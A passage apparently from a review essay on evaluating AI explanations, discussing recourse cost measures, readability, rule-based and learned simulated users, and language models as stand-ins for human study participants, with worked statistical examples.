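The bank's hidden rule was to refuse any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income. The researchers left income out of the plans because otherwise every plan would have recommended raising it, so none of the listed changes would have reversed the decision by itself. A participant who doubted that two more hours of telework a day would get them a car loan was right. The experiment therefore can't show how people would judge a small change that really would reverse the decision. A later paper, *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025), proposes a measure that takes account of how relevant each input is to the decision criteria.

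Generic distance can also treat a minor change as at least as large as a major one. Tominaga and colleagues scaled every change to between 0 and 1. Starting to use LinkedIn, a change from "no" to "yes", counted as 1, so becoming president of the company couldn't count as more. Almost any set of weights from a lending expert would separate those two changes.

The experiment used some domain knowledge before it measured distance. Its rules excluded changes that were impossible or extremely rare, such as losing a degree or a year of service. Participants also reported whether their plans contained anything they personally couldn't change, and the researchers removed the 72 of 1,810 evaluations (4%) that involved such a plan before the analysis. The findings on distance therefore apply only to plans that participants considered possible, not to plans with an infinite cost.

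### Readability and the reader's education

Generic measures, such as readability formulas, also exist for written explanations. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with people's judgements. Its explanations answer general questions, such as why the sky is blue, and don't describe a model's decisions, but the study is still useful evidence about one part of context, the reader's expertise.

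Joshi and colleagues collected 13,392 "why" questions and asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to answer each one for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education. For 400 of the questions, participants acting as educators judged which level each answer suited, without knowing the intended one. Three people judged each answer, and the majority decided. About half of GPT-4's answers matched their intended level, compared with 33% for random guessing. For 40 questions, the researchers put together answers from websites, and 79% of those matched their intended level.

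Most of GPT-4's answers fell between high school and college difficulty regardless of who they were for, although the average readability scores differed by level. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, where a higher score means easier text, the answers averaged 53.8 for elementary school, 45.5 for high school and 34.7 for graduate school. Scores within each level had a standard deviation of about 14, which is more than the gap between neighbouring levels. An evaluator who checked only the averages would miss this overlap and conclude that the model had adapted its answers to the reader.

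Even so, the Flesch-Kincaid score, the estimated reading time and the share of uncommon words all correlated significantly with the level that participants perceived. Generic measures have a poor record, but these three could give a rough warning that a text is too difficult.

Readability doesn't measure what a reader already knows, so Joshi and colleagues ran a second study with learners. They recruited adults with an elementary school education, a high school education or a graduate degree in physics or psychology, and used 40 questions with five participants per question in each group. An answer counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected it to something familiar. The reader received the next harder version if nothing was new, or the next easier one if the new concept didn't connect.

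This study used GPT-4 answers that the earlier participants had judged to be at the right level. Among physics graduates, only 19% of questions had an informative answer that matched the reader's level, so even people's judgement that a text suits graduates was a poor guide to whether graduates would learn from it. On average across the educational levels, website answers were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's, in relative terms.

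The figure is low partly because, under this definition, a clear and accurate answer fails if the reader already knows its content. A physicist who wanted to confirm what she remembered about light might have been satisfied with such an answer. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the researchers gave it simple instructions with no examples, so current models may do better.

### Costs that take account of difficulty

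All of the measures above leave out how hard a change is, which the pragmatism measure adds. Far fewer tests cover measures that include this difficulty, and their results depend heavily on where the weights come from.

Choudhury and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They created fictional loan applications with five inputs: income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested. Participants saw a refused application with two plans and chose the plan they preferred. The researchers picked pairs in which one plan had the smaller plain distance and the other had the lower weighted cost.

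The researchers first ran a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, for which the researchers set the weights themselves. They then interviewed 41 people twice over Zoom. In the first interview, each person chose between 25 pairs of plans, and the researchers used these choices to estimate personal weights with the method of Rawal and Lakkaraju, which nobody had previously tested on real users. In the second interview, each person chose between 15 new pairs that compared their personal weights with plain distance.

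| Source of the weights | Participants | How often they chose the plan with the lower weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 20 crowd workers | 36% on average |
| Rankings from the pilot study, the same for everyone | 41 interviewees | 40–60% for most of them |
| Each person's own earlier choices | The same 41 interviewees | 80% on average |

In the pilot study, people chose the plan with the smaller plain distance about 64% of the time. They chose the plan with the smaller distance under the researchers' weights only about 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The study included only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so 64% is not a general success rate for plain distance. A bank that used either measure on ordinary pairs would probably find that it matched people's choices more often.

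This pilot is the closest available test of pragmatism as Nauta and colleagues described it, with weights set before consulting any users, and the outcome was bad. But computer scientists set the weights. Loan officers or debt advisers might have done better, and nobody seems to have checked. Still, participants' comments suggest that any shared set of weights would run into problems. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, which contradicted the researchers' weights. When two others ranked the five inputs, one put credit score second and the other last.

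Personal weights worked much better. Of the 41 interviewees, 31 chose the plan with the lower personal cost at least 70% of the time, and only two chose it less than half the time. This supports measuring cost as a weighted sum of the changes. But the weights came from users, so the result is evidence for asking applicants about their preferences, not for relying on expert knowledge in their place. It also shows only that people's choices in one interview predicted their own choices in another. Many participants came from university mailing lists or heard about the study from friends, and no participant had a real loan at stake.

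### Limits that people won't cross

Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether people have limits on how far they will change an input. They offered each participant two plans and gradually made the preferred one harder until the participant switched to the other or rejected both. For example, if someone chose to raise their income from $5,000 to $5,500 a month, the interviewer would raise the target to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on.

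People gave practical reasons for their limits. One refused any plan that needed a credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20%, because they would require a new job. An experienced lender could probably have predicted both limits. Rounding the numbers made no difference to people's choices. When one plan asked for an income of $5,257.29 and the other for $5,500, people chose each type about half the time.

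The researchers combined limits and weights into a two-step model of how people choose plans. A plan must first satisfy |Δᵢ| ≤ αᵢ for every input *i*, where Δᵢ is the plan's change to that input and αᵢ is the largest change the person will accept. The model then predicts that the person will choose the passing plan with the lowest personal weighted cost.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the second step on the 32 cases, out of 369, where both plans were acceptable. The model correctly predicted 27 of them (84%), but with so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. They acknowledge that they built the model from the same interviews they used to test it, so its accuracy on new people may be lower.

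In the other 337 cases, which may be more important, at most one of the two plans was acceptable, so the weights could not affect the choice. The interviewers deliberately pushed people towards their limits, which made such cases more common than they would be in a bank's letters. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator should find out what people will refuse before estimating precise weights for the rest.

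A study of GAM Coach, an interactive tool for people whose loan applications a model has rejected, supports the same conclusion. Users can mark each input as easy, hard or impossible to change, set an acceptable range for it, and ask for new plans. The researchers analysed data from 41 crowd workers, after excluding nine who failed a quiz about the tool. Each participant chose a rejected applicant they felt comfortable pretending to be and searched until they found at least one satisfactory plan.

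Thirty-three of the 41 participants chose plans that reflected their own settings, and eight chose one of the default plans. The chosen plans changed only 2.11 inputs on average, which gives some support to sparsity as a measure. Inputs that no chosen plan changed were mostly hard to change in real life, such as the number of past bankruptcies. But participants disagreed sharply about how easily they could change the size of the loan. They had set it as "very easy to change" for six of the chosen plans and "impossible to change" for nine. Someone with general knowledge of lending could have predicted that bankruptcies would be hard to change, but not which applicants needed the full amount.

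This study was exploratory and doesn't establish that the settings predicted people's choices. Participants who kept searching after the default plans mostly saw plans that followed their settings, so they were bound to choose many of them. A stronger test would have mixed in plans that ignored the settings, without telling participants which plans those were.

Some participants also chose plans for benefits unrelated to the loan. One liked using less of their available credit because it would be good for them anyway. Participants in the interviews by Choudhury and colleagues also mentioned the long-term value of a better credit score. The pragmatism measure counts only effort, so it would not include such benefits.

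In the human evaluation by Yadav and colleagues, three undergraduate research assistants with a background in computer science preferred the new method's plans 57% of the time. They were pretending to be 100 hypothetical users, whose preferences the researchers gave them, and they didn't know which method had produced which plan. The result shows that the method follows stated preferences fairly well, but not that the costs match what real applicants want.

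Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that no one had seriously benchmarked cost functions before, either computationally or from a human perspective. They proposed four tests of whether a cost function meets the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance, a weaker standard than predicting what an applicant will do. Costs based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when language models supplied additional judgements.

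The evidence for the pragmatism measure is better for some parts than for others. Infinite costs for impossible changes have reasonable support, since only 4% of evaluations in the Japanese experiment still had an impossible change when general rules were used. Finite weights have support when they come from the person concerned. There is no good evidence yet for shared weights that experts set in advance, which are the cheapest option and the one that would really replace users.

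### Ratings, confidence and better decisions

A computed measure that predicted users' ratings perfectly would still be a poor substitute for a user study if ratings were the wrong outcome to measure. Answers to the five questions Liedeker and colleagues asked were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.88), and a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation. As with the scale by Wijekoon and colleagues, participants may mostly have been reporting one general impression. A rating of satisfaction or plausibility may therefore be weak evidence of whether the explanation met a particular need.

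Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, recorded people's decisions as well as their opinions. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its inputs. For a refused applicant, such an explanation might show that her income lowered her score by 20 points and her debts by 5. The versions differ in what they put in place of an input when they calculate the score without it.

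In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, one of which contained real financial transactions. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the Shapley values and short written reasons, in the same layout for every version. Some cases came without an explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether each case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

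The researchers also computed standard metrics for the explanations. One was sparsity, which in this study meant how much an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. They divided the sum of the absolute Shapley values by the square root of the sum of their squares. If one of four inputs has a value of 4 and the rest have 0, the result is 4 / √16 = 1. If all four have a value of 1, it is 4 / √4 = 2, so a lower number means a more selective explanation. To measure faithfulness, they removed inputs in order of their supposed importance and checked how quickly the model became uncertain.

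These metrics poorly predicted how clear analysts found an explanation and how confident they felt. None of the eight versions made analysts' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made analysts more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. An evaluator using a metric that perfectly predicted confidence would have selected the explanations that made analysts most confident, with no gain in accuracy.

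This audit is useful because it compares what people reported with how well they did their work. It adds nothing about domain-based costs, since Shapley values don't recommend changes for anyone to carry out.

More specific questions may produce more useful ratings. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) describes a questionnaire about whether people could act on the information in an explanation. Its ratings agreed with the judgements of other participants, who compared explanations in pairs. This suggests that people can tell which explanations are more actionable when the question is specific enough. But both groups were giving opinions, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone would act on the explanations.

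The same limitation applies to the experiments on recourse. Participants in the Japanese experiment reported whether they would carry out a plan, and those in the interviews and the GAM Coach study chose between plans for imaginary applicants. None of them actually carried out a plan, such as clearing a debt or looking for a better job. De Toni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that research on recourse still lacked tests on real users, because it is hard to create a realistic situation in which people feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. The later studies involved real people, and one used their real personal details, but the refusals were still hypothetical.

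## Simulated users, from fixed rules to language models

The pragmatism measure leaves out the person who reads the explanation. The other substitute that Nauta and colleagues found is the simulated user, whose response to the explanation the evaluator scores as if it came from a person. Simulated users range from a one-line rule to a large language model. All of them rely on assumptions about how people use explanations, and those assumptions are easiest to see in the oldest simulated users.

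### Rules that stand in for a careful reader

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used explanation method. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model that approximates the original model on similar inputs. The explanation is a short list of input features, each with a weight.

In their experiments, models sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, and the explanations listed up to ten words. The first experiment with a simulated user tested whether an explanation shows its reader when to distrust a prediction:

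1. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy.
2. They removed the marked words from each review and ran the model again. If its prediction changed, the right response was to distrust the original prediction.
3. The simulated user had only the explanation. It removed the marked words from the list and added up the remaining weights. If the total now favoured the other class, it distrusted the prediction.
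4. They compared its responses with the right ones.

In a loan version, the simulated user might be an officer who distrusts postcodes. Suppose the explanation of a refusal gives income a weight of +2, debt −1 and postcode −3. The total is −2, but without the postcode it is +1, so the officer distrusts the refusal. If debt were −3 and postcode −0.5, the total would stay negative without the postcode, and the officer would trust the refusal.

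This simulated user knows exactly which inputs are unreliable, reads every line, makes no arithmetic mistakes and has no opinion about the applicant. A real officer might accept the refusal because she is busy, or reject it because the applicant sounded sensible on the phone.

The rule also changed with the explanation method. Two of LIME's three rivals listed words without weights, so the simulated user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a marked word. One of these rivals picked its ten words at random. With a quarter of all words marked, ten random words have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of including no marked word, so the user would distrust roughly 94% of predictions regardless of the model. LIME scored significantly better than all three rivals, but part of its lead over these two came from the rule. The comparison with the third rival, which did give weights, is fairer.

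In the second experiment, the simulated user chose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless inputs that were correlated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of models whose accuracy was almost equal on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user saw explanations of a few predictions and marked every meaningless input that appeared in them. It then counted the predictions in the whole validation set that depended on the marked inputs, and chose the model with fewer such predictions.

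This makes stronger assumptions, because the simulated user recognises every meaningless input on sight and never mistakes a useful one for meaningless. It also applies what it has learned to 320 validation predictions, which few people would do by hand. The simulated user chose the better model more often with LIME than with the rival method that removes the most influential words first, and LIME worked best when a further method picked a varied set of predictions to explain.

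Ribeiro and colleagues then tested people on a similar choice. Both models classified texts as Christian or atheist, but one relied heavily on accidental clues such as email headers. That model was more accurate on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). For each combination of methods for producing and selecting explanations, 100 Mechanical Turk workers saw six explanations from each model and chose the model they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly under every combination. As in the simulations, LIME beat its rival, and a varied set of examples beat a random one.

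This is a good result for such a crude simulated user, though it covers only one task. People could make the judgement the rule assumed, because anyone can see that the word "Host" has nothing to do with religion. But a refused credit applicant who reads that her "revolving utilisation" counted against her may not know whether it should have.

### Counting changed faces

The other early simulated user in the review by Nauta and colleagues came from Singla and colleagues. Their method explains an image classifier by altering the image until the output changes. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) describes their test, which used two classifiers that detect smiles, one biased by gender and one not. If an explanation of "smiling" also turns a man's face into a woman's, this suggests that the classifier associates smiling with women. A second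 classifier judged the gender in each altered image, and the score was the share of explanations in which gender changed. A good explanation method was supposed to score high for the biased classifier and low for the unbiased one.

The assumed user here is an auditor who notices every change of gender and takes it as evidence of bias. The 2021 paper disputes that a higher share of explanations that change the gender is always better, and compares the share with the classifier's measured bias instead. If the measured bias is 60%, Singla's scoring ranks a method that changes the gender in 95% of its explanations above one that does so in 60%, although the higher-ranked method would lead the auditor to overestimate the bias.

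### A user trained for the task

Someone who writes a fixed rule has to specify in advance how people will use an explanation. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) let a program learn this instead. Their method, SimEvals, starts with a question that users would answer, such as "What will the model predict for this person?" The evaluator generates many examples of what a user would see, including the explanation, together with the right answers. A machine learning model, called the agent, trains on some of these examples and then answers new ones. The evaluator trains a separate agent for each kind of explanation and compares their accuracy.

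Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

- In *forward simulation*, the user predicts a model's output. The human results came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal.
- In *counterfactual reasoning*, the user says whether the output would rise if one input rose. People saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture, and said whether a longer one would cost more.
- In the *data bug* task, the user says whether a model learned from faulty data, in which someone had filled in missing values with the average.

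For each of the second and third tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 for each kind of explanation. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. Besides LIME, the explanations included Anchors (if-then rules), SHAP (based on Shapley values) and GAM (a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input).

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
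|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The large gaps between methods in the agents' results also appeared in people's. In counterfactual reasoning, agents did far better with LIME than with the other methods, and people who had LIME did significantly better than everyone else. In the data bug task, both agents and people did better with SHAP and GAM. LIME came out best in one task and near the bottom in another, which a general quality score could not have predicted.

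The agents' accuracy does not predict how well people will do. With LIME, the agent reached 93% accuracy in counterfactual reasoning after four training examples, while people averaged 69% after 15 practice questions. Only some of the people had worked out how to use the explanation.

The small differences between the agents' scores did not carry over to people either. In counterfactual reasoning, the agents did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's average scores were in the opposite order. None of the differences in people's scores was significant, but those who had SHAP scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 48%.

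People may have misread the scores. A positive SHAP score means that an input's current value pushes the output up, but does not imply that a higher value would push it up further. Many participants in a pilot study made this mistake, so Chen and colleagues shortened the instructions for the main study. An agent has no such preconceptions and learns whatever connection exists between the explanation and the right answer. Its accuracy therefore shows how much useful information an explanation contains, but not whether a person would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

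Complexity can cause a similar problem. With enough training data, an agent may do better with a longer, more detailed explanation, while people usually do worse. Chen and colleagues limited the furniture task to two inputs because people in the pilots struggled with three. Agents also do not get tired or skip the explanation, whereas the loan officer might.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an existing user study of fraud detection, which had found no significant difference between three explanation methods. The simulation results generally matched this finding. The paper counts the match in favour of the approach, but also says that the sample size limited the statistical power. The match is weak evidence if the user study was too small to detect a difference.

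### Language models as participants

An agent in SimEvals can only answer the question it was trained on, so it can't answer questions about whether an explanation was helpful or whether it would follow the advice. A language model can answer such questions without special training, so a researcher can give it the same questionnaire as a person. But the assumption about the user is then much harder to state, because the researcher relies on the model having learned how people tend to respond from a vast amount of human writing.

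Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, tried this with an experiment by Celar and Byrne. The human participants had used an app that judged either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, a familiar question, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The app explained its answers with causes or counterfactuals. Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, predicted the app's answer in 16 new cases, and said how confident they were in each prediction.

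Bombassei De Bona and colleagues replaced the participants with seven language models. For each of the three tasks, they checked whether familiarity, the kind of explanation and the combination of the two had the same effect on the models as on people, for a total of nine results. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six. The models did best on predictions and worst on confidence.

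Six matches out of nine could be due to chance. If each result were a coin toss, a single model would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and six was the best score among seven models. This comparison is rough because a match also depended on which group had the higher average. GPT-4o Mini's answers also did not fully meet the assumptions of the statistical test, and the original paper may have been in the training data of any of the models.

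Larger models did not always do better. The larger Qwen 2 did much better than the smaller one, but with Llama 3 the smaller model did better. Letting the models see their earlier answers generally helped, perhaps because human participants also learn as they go.

### Fourteen models and five human studies

The most extensive test so far is by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. Each study had compared several kinds of explanation by a practical result:

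- *Teaching.* Warren and colleagues taught people to judge blood alcohol levels with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or none.
- *Reliance.* Chen, Liao and colleagues had people predict incomes with no AI, with AI advice and a list of the important inputs, or with AI advice and two similar cases.
- *Engagement.* Herlocker and colleagues asked people how likely they were to see a film after reading one of various explanations for why a system had recommended it. Kenny and colleagues used six of these, including a version with no explanation.
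- *Model improvement.* In a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a diabetes model with one of three dashboards. One described the data, one described the model and the third combined the two.
- *Recourse.* This was the Japanese car-loan experiment by Tominaga and colleagues, with people's willingness to act as the result.

Kenny and colleagues did not expect the models to reproduce people's actual scores. They asked only whether the models put the explanations in the same order, since an evaluator usually wants to know which explanation is best. Their measure of agreement, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders. If there are no ties, the formula is:

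ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of explanations and *d* is the difference between an explanation's two ranks. In the model improvement study, people did best with the combined dashboard, then the one about data, then the one about the model. If a simulator swaps the first two, the differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

| Human study | What the models had to order | Average ρ | Lowest and highest model |
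|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6 explanations | 0.76 | 0.41, 0.90 |
| Teaching | 3 explanations | 0.71 | −0.50, 1.00 |
| Reliance | 3 conditions | 0.67 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| Model improvement | 3 dashboards | 0.57 | −0.50, 1.00 |
| Recourse | 200 plans, by distance | 0.51 | 0.15, 0.76 |

The average over all models and studies was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B the lowest, 0.31. Newer models were not consistently better; Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.76 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61.

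### What a score of 0.65 is worth

Three of the five studies had only three conditions, which a simulator can put in six orders. One order gives a ρ of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1. A random order therefore matches the human one a sixth of the time and scores 0.5 or better half of the time. Twenty of the 42 results in these three studies were exactly 0.5, and a single score of 0.5 is not enough to distinguish a simulator from random ordering.

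Overall, the results are clearly better than chance. The models matched the human order exactly in 18 of the 42 cases, while random orders would have matched it in about seven, and only three results were negative. But the 42 cases are not independent. The models come from five developers, who probably trained them on much of the same text, so they may share biases and succeed or fail together.

Kenny and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the models' answers, but they treated the human order as fixed, although it is uncertain too. In the teaching study, people's accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. A repeat of the study with new participants could easily put the three conditions in another order, and a perfect score in the table would then become imperfect.

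Kenny and colleagues also changed the task for the teaching test. The formula for blood alcohol is well known, so they sensibly replaced it with an artificial one that used five unnamed inputs, to stop the models from relying on memory. However, the prompt with counterfactuals contained ten labelled examples, while the prompt without explanations contained only five. The models may have done better with counterfactuals simply because they had more data, in which case the test measured the information in the explanation, much as SimEvals do.

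The engagement study offers better evidence, because six explanations can be ranked in 720 orders. Here too, most of the human differences were tiny. Five of the six averages lay between 4.93 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and the sixth was 3.94. The models may have picked up real differences that small, or the results, which Herlocker and colleagues published in 2000, may have been in their training data. When Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the published ratings, its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (*r* = 0.21). But GPT-4o had the second-lowest score on this study, and Kenny and colleagues did not report the same check for GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, which had the highest scores.

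The recourse test is the most relevant to refused applicants but the least convincing. The original materials were not available, so Kenny and colleagues generated 200 plans for 39 applicants from an old German credit dataset. Each model rated its willingness to carry out each plan from 1 to 7. There were no human ratings of these plans for comparison, so the score measures only how consistently a model's willingness ratings fell as the plans' generic distance grew.

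Whether such a distance predicts willingness is disputed, since Tominaga and colleagues found it little use beyond the closest plans. A program that ignored the applicant and rated every plan by its distance would score a perfect 1 on this test, while one that faithfully copied the Japanese participants would score lower. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure direct agreement with people, but they still include the result in the average of 0.65. Including it lowers the average, which is about 0.68 over the other four studies, but the result provides very little evidence about the models as substitutes for applicants.

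In a smaller analysis, Kenny and colleagues compared the models' reasons with 13 comments from the Japanese participants. Complaints that a plan took too much effort were clearly associated with lower willingness in 11 of the 14 models, as one would expect from people. Criticism that a change was too small to explain a refusal was associated with lower ratings of the explanation in most models, but the association was clear in only four.

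### Where the models failed

The two newest Claude models each scored −0.5 on model improvement but had perfect scores for teaching and reliance. In this study, each model had five attempts to improve a diabetes classifier by choosing which inputs and which patients to train it on. After each attempt, the model received the new classifier's accuracy on 116 cases.

A single case changes the accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, so an attempt could easily look best by luck. Kenny and colleagues examined the fourth attempt in 420 runs. Only 40 set a new record, and 19 of those did so by a single case. In 21% of the attempts, the model's reasoning contradicted numbers in its prompt. These errors were about as common in successful attempts as in the others, so they do not explain the failures.

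The average omits a second failure. In another version of the reliance study, people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession. The language models did this so well unaided that explanations could improve their results very little. Kenny and colleagues therefore moved this version to an appendix and used only the income task for the main score. They also left out an analysis of how willingness depends on the number of changes in a plan, and they say they decided this after seeing the results. Both decisions are defensible, but someone evaluating a new explanation without human data would not know which results to set aside.

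The biographies also suggest a general difficulty with using language models to simulate novices. An explanation for novices should help people who don't already know the answer, but a language model often knows it already.

### When an ordering survives the simulator's errors

Kenny and colleagues give a simple condition under which a simulator with inaccurate scores still puts two explanations in the right order. Let H be the average result for people, M the average for the simulator, and e the simulator's error, so that M = H + e. For explanations A and B:

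M_A − M_B = (H_A − H_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Suppose people do better with A, so H_A − H_B is positive. The simulator also prefers A if the whole right-hand side is positive. This is certain if the difference between the two errors is smaller than the difference between people:

|e_A − e_B| < H_A − H_B

If the simulator is equally wrong about both explanations, the errors cancel out when the two are compared. Suppose 60% of refused applicants would act on letter A and 55% on letter B, a gap of five points. The table shows three invented simulators.

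| Error on A | Error on B | Difference between errors | Simulator's result for A and B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +18 | 2 | 80% and 73% | Correct |
| −3 | +4 | 7 | 57% and 59% | Reversed |
| +10 | −5 | 15 | 70% and 50% | Correct |

The first simulator meets the condition and ranks the letters correctly, although it is off by about 20 points on each. The second is much more accurate but ranks them incorrectly because its errors go in opposite directions. The third breaks the condition but still ranks them correctly because its errors happen to favour A. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

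An evaluator can't check the condition without the human results, which would make the simulator unnecessary. The condition is still useful for showing what to worry about. Errors cancel when the two explanations are alike in everything that affects people and programs differently. If one letter is much longer than the other, the errors don't cancel, because a language model reads every word and an applicant may give up after the first paragraph. The same is true if people misread one explanation and the program doesn't, as may have happened with SHAP.

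The condition also implies that simulators should be more reliable when people's results differ widely between explanations. Kenny and colleagues checked this with 26 pairs of explanations from four of the studies. The larger the relative difference in people's results, the more of the 14 models ordered the pair correctly (ρ = 0.54), and few models failed on the largest differences. The pairs overlap, so this is only a rough pattern. Still, it slightly weakens the case for the method, because a competent designer could also predict large differences without a simulator.

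### One model is not a population

Even a simulator with the right averages can hide how much people differ. Kenny and colleagues separate the variation in people's responses into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages

The first part arises because one person might answer differently on another day. The second reflects lasting differences between people, such as what they know, own or want. Asking one language model the same question many times also produces varied answers, but nothing guarantees that they vary the way people's answers do.

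Suppose half of the refused applicants can work overtime and would always rate a plan to raise their income at 6 out of 7, while the other half would always rate it at 2. The average is 4 and the variance is also 4, all of it due to differences between people. A language model that answers 4 nearly every time matches the average but not the variance. From its answers, the bank would conclude that applicants are lukewarm about the plan, when half of them would readily carry it out and the other half need a different one.

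Making the answers more varied doesn't solve this. If the model answered 6 half of the time and 2 the other half, the spread would be right, but the bank still wouldn't know which answer fits which applicant. The bank could describe each applicant in the prompt, as Kenny and colleagues did with the profiles of their 39 applicants. But a profile contains only what the bank knows, which doesn't include the offer of overtime.

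Bombassei De Bona and colleagues analysed their results twice, once averaging several runs for each answer and once treating every run as a separate participant to imitate the diversity of a human group. Averaging brought the models closer to the human conclusions in 11 of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other three. The models were thus more useful for estimating the typical response than for simulating a group of different people.

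More samples don't help either if the model is wrong about people, because they only make its wrong answer more precise. A model's answers settle quickly, and Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses were enough to recover 93% of a model's own pairwise orderings, and 300 were enough for 97%.

None of these studies tests whether simulated participants represent particular groups well, such as older applicants or those with little schooling. A simulator could be right on average and still be badly wrong about a minority. For a bank, that minority may be the applicants whose needs the bank knows least about.

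### Screening before a user study

The researchers who developed these methods mostly agree with this criticism. Chen and colleagues write that SimEvals should inform studies with people, not replace them. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), also judges it unrealistic to replace people with SimEvals, because the agents leave out cognitive biases, and recommends more effort on modelling how people think. Kenny and colleagues expect their results "not to replace user testing" and warn that misuse could favour explanations that work well for models but poorly for the people affected.

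They recommend simulation for explanations of clearly different kinds, with a control without an explanation, several rewordings of the prompt and, if possible, models from several developers. The evaluator can then test the most promising candidates on people. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) has 14 language models rate explanations of recommendations on six qualities. It, too, is about prototypes rather than final evaluation.

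Simulation can also improve the design of the user study. In the data bug task, agents with SHAP explanations were right only 63% of the time with a single case, but almost always right with 100 or more. Chen and colleagues therefore showed people charts of 1,000 cases at once. Without the simulation, they might have shown people too few cases to find the bug and concluded that SHAP didn't help.

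When a simulator screens explanations for a user study, the study will probably expose a poor explanation that the simulator ranked too highly. But a good explanation ranked last is never tested, so nobody discovers the mistake. A bank can guard against this by including one or two low-ranked letters in the study with real applicants.

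## When a proxy can replace a user study

Explanations screened with a simulator still need to be tested in a study with people. Banks and hospitals would often like to skip that study. Doshi-Velez and Kim name three situations in which skipping it may be appropriate: someone has already validated the class of model or explanation with people, the method is still immature, or an experiment on people would be unethical.

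A proxy is credible only if earlier studies with people have validated it. If experiments have shown that lay people can follow decision trees up to five levels deep, a researcher who makes such trees more accurate without making them deeper can fairly claim to have improved something people can use. A method may be too immature for a user study, or the study may be unethical, but neither reason makes the proxy more accurate.

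Cost is also only a practical reason for using a proxy. An evaluator can still use one for a practical reason if the decision allows for the proxy being wrong. A developer with a half-finished method only has to decide whether to keep working on it, and a mistake wastes a few weeks. A bank that can't ethically run a trial still has to send refused applicants a letter. It can pick the one with the best computed score, but it should record that nobody has tested it and check later how many recipients obtain credit.

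### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Researchers use it because they can usually measure it much sooner. Doshi-Velez and Kim give a related example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment.

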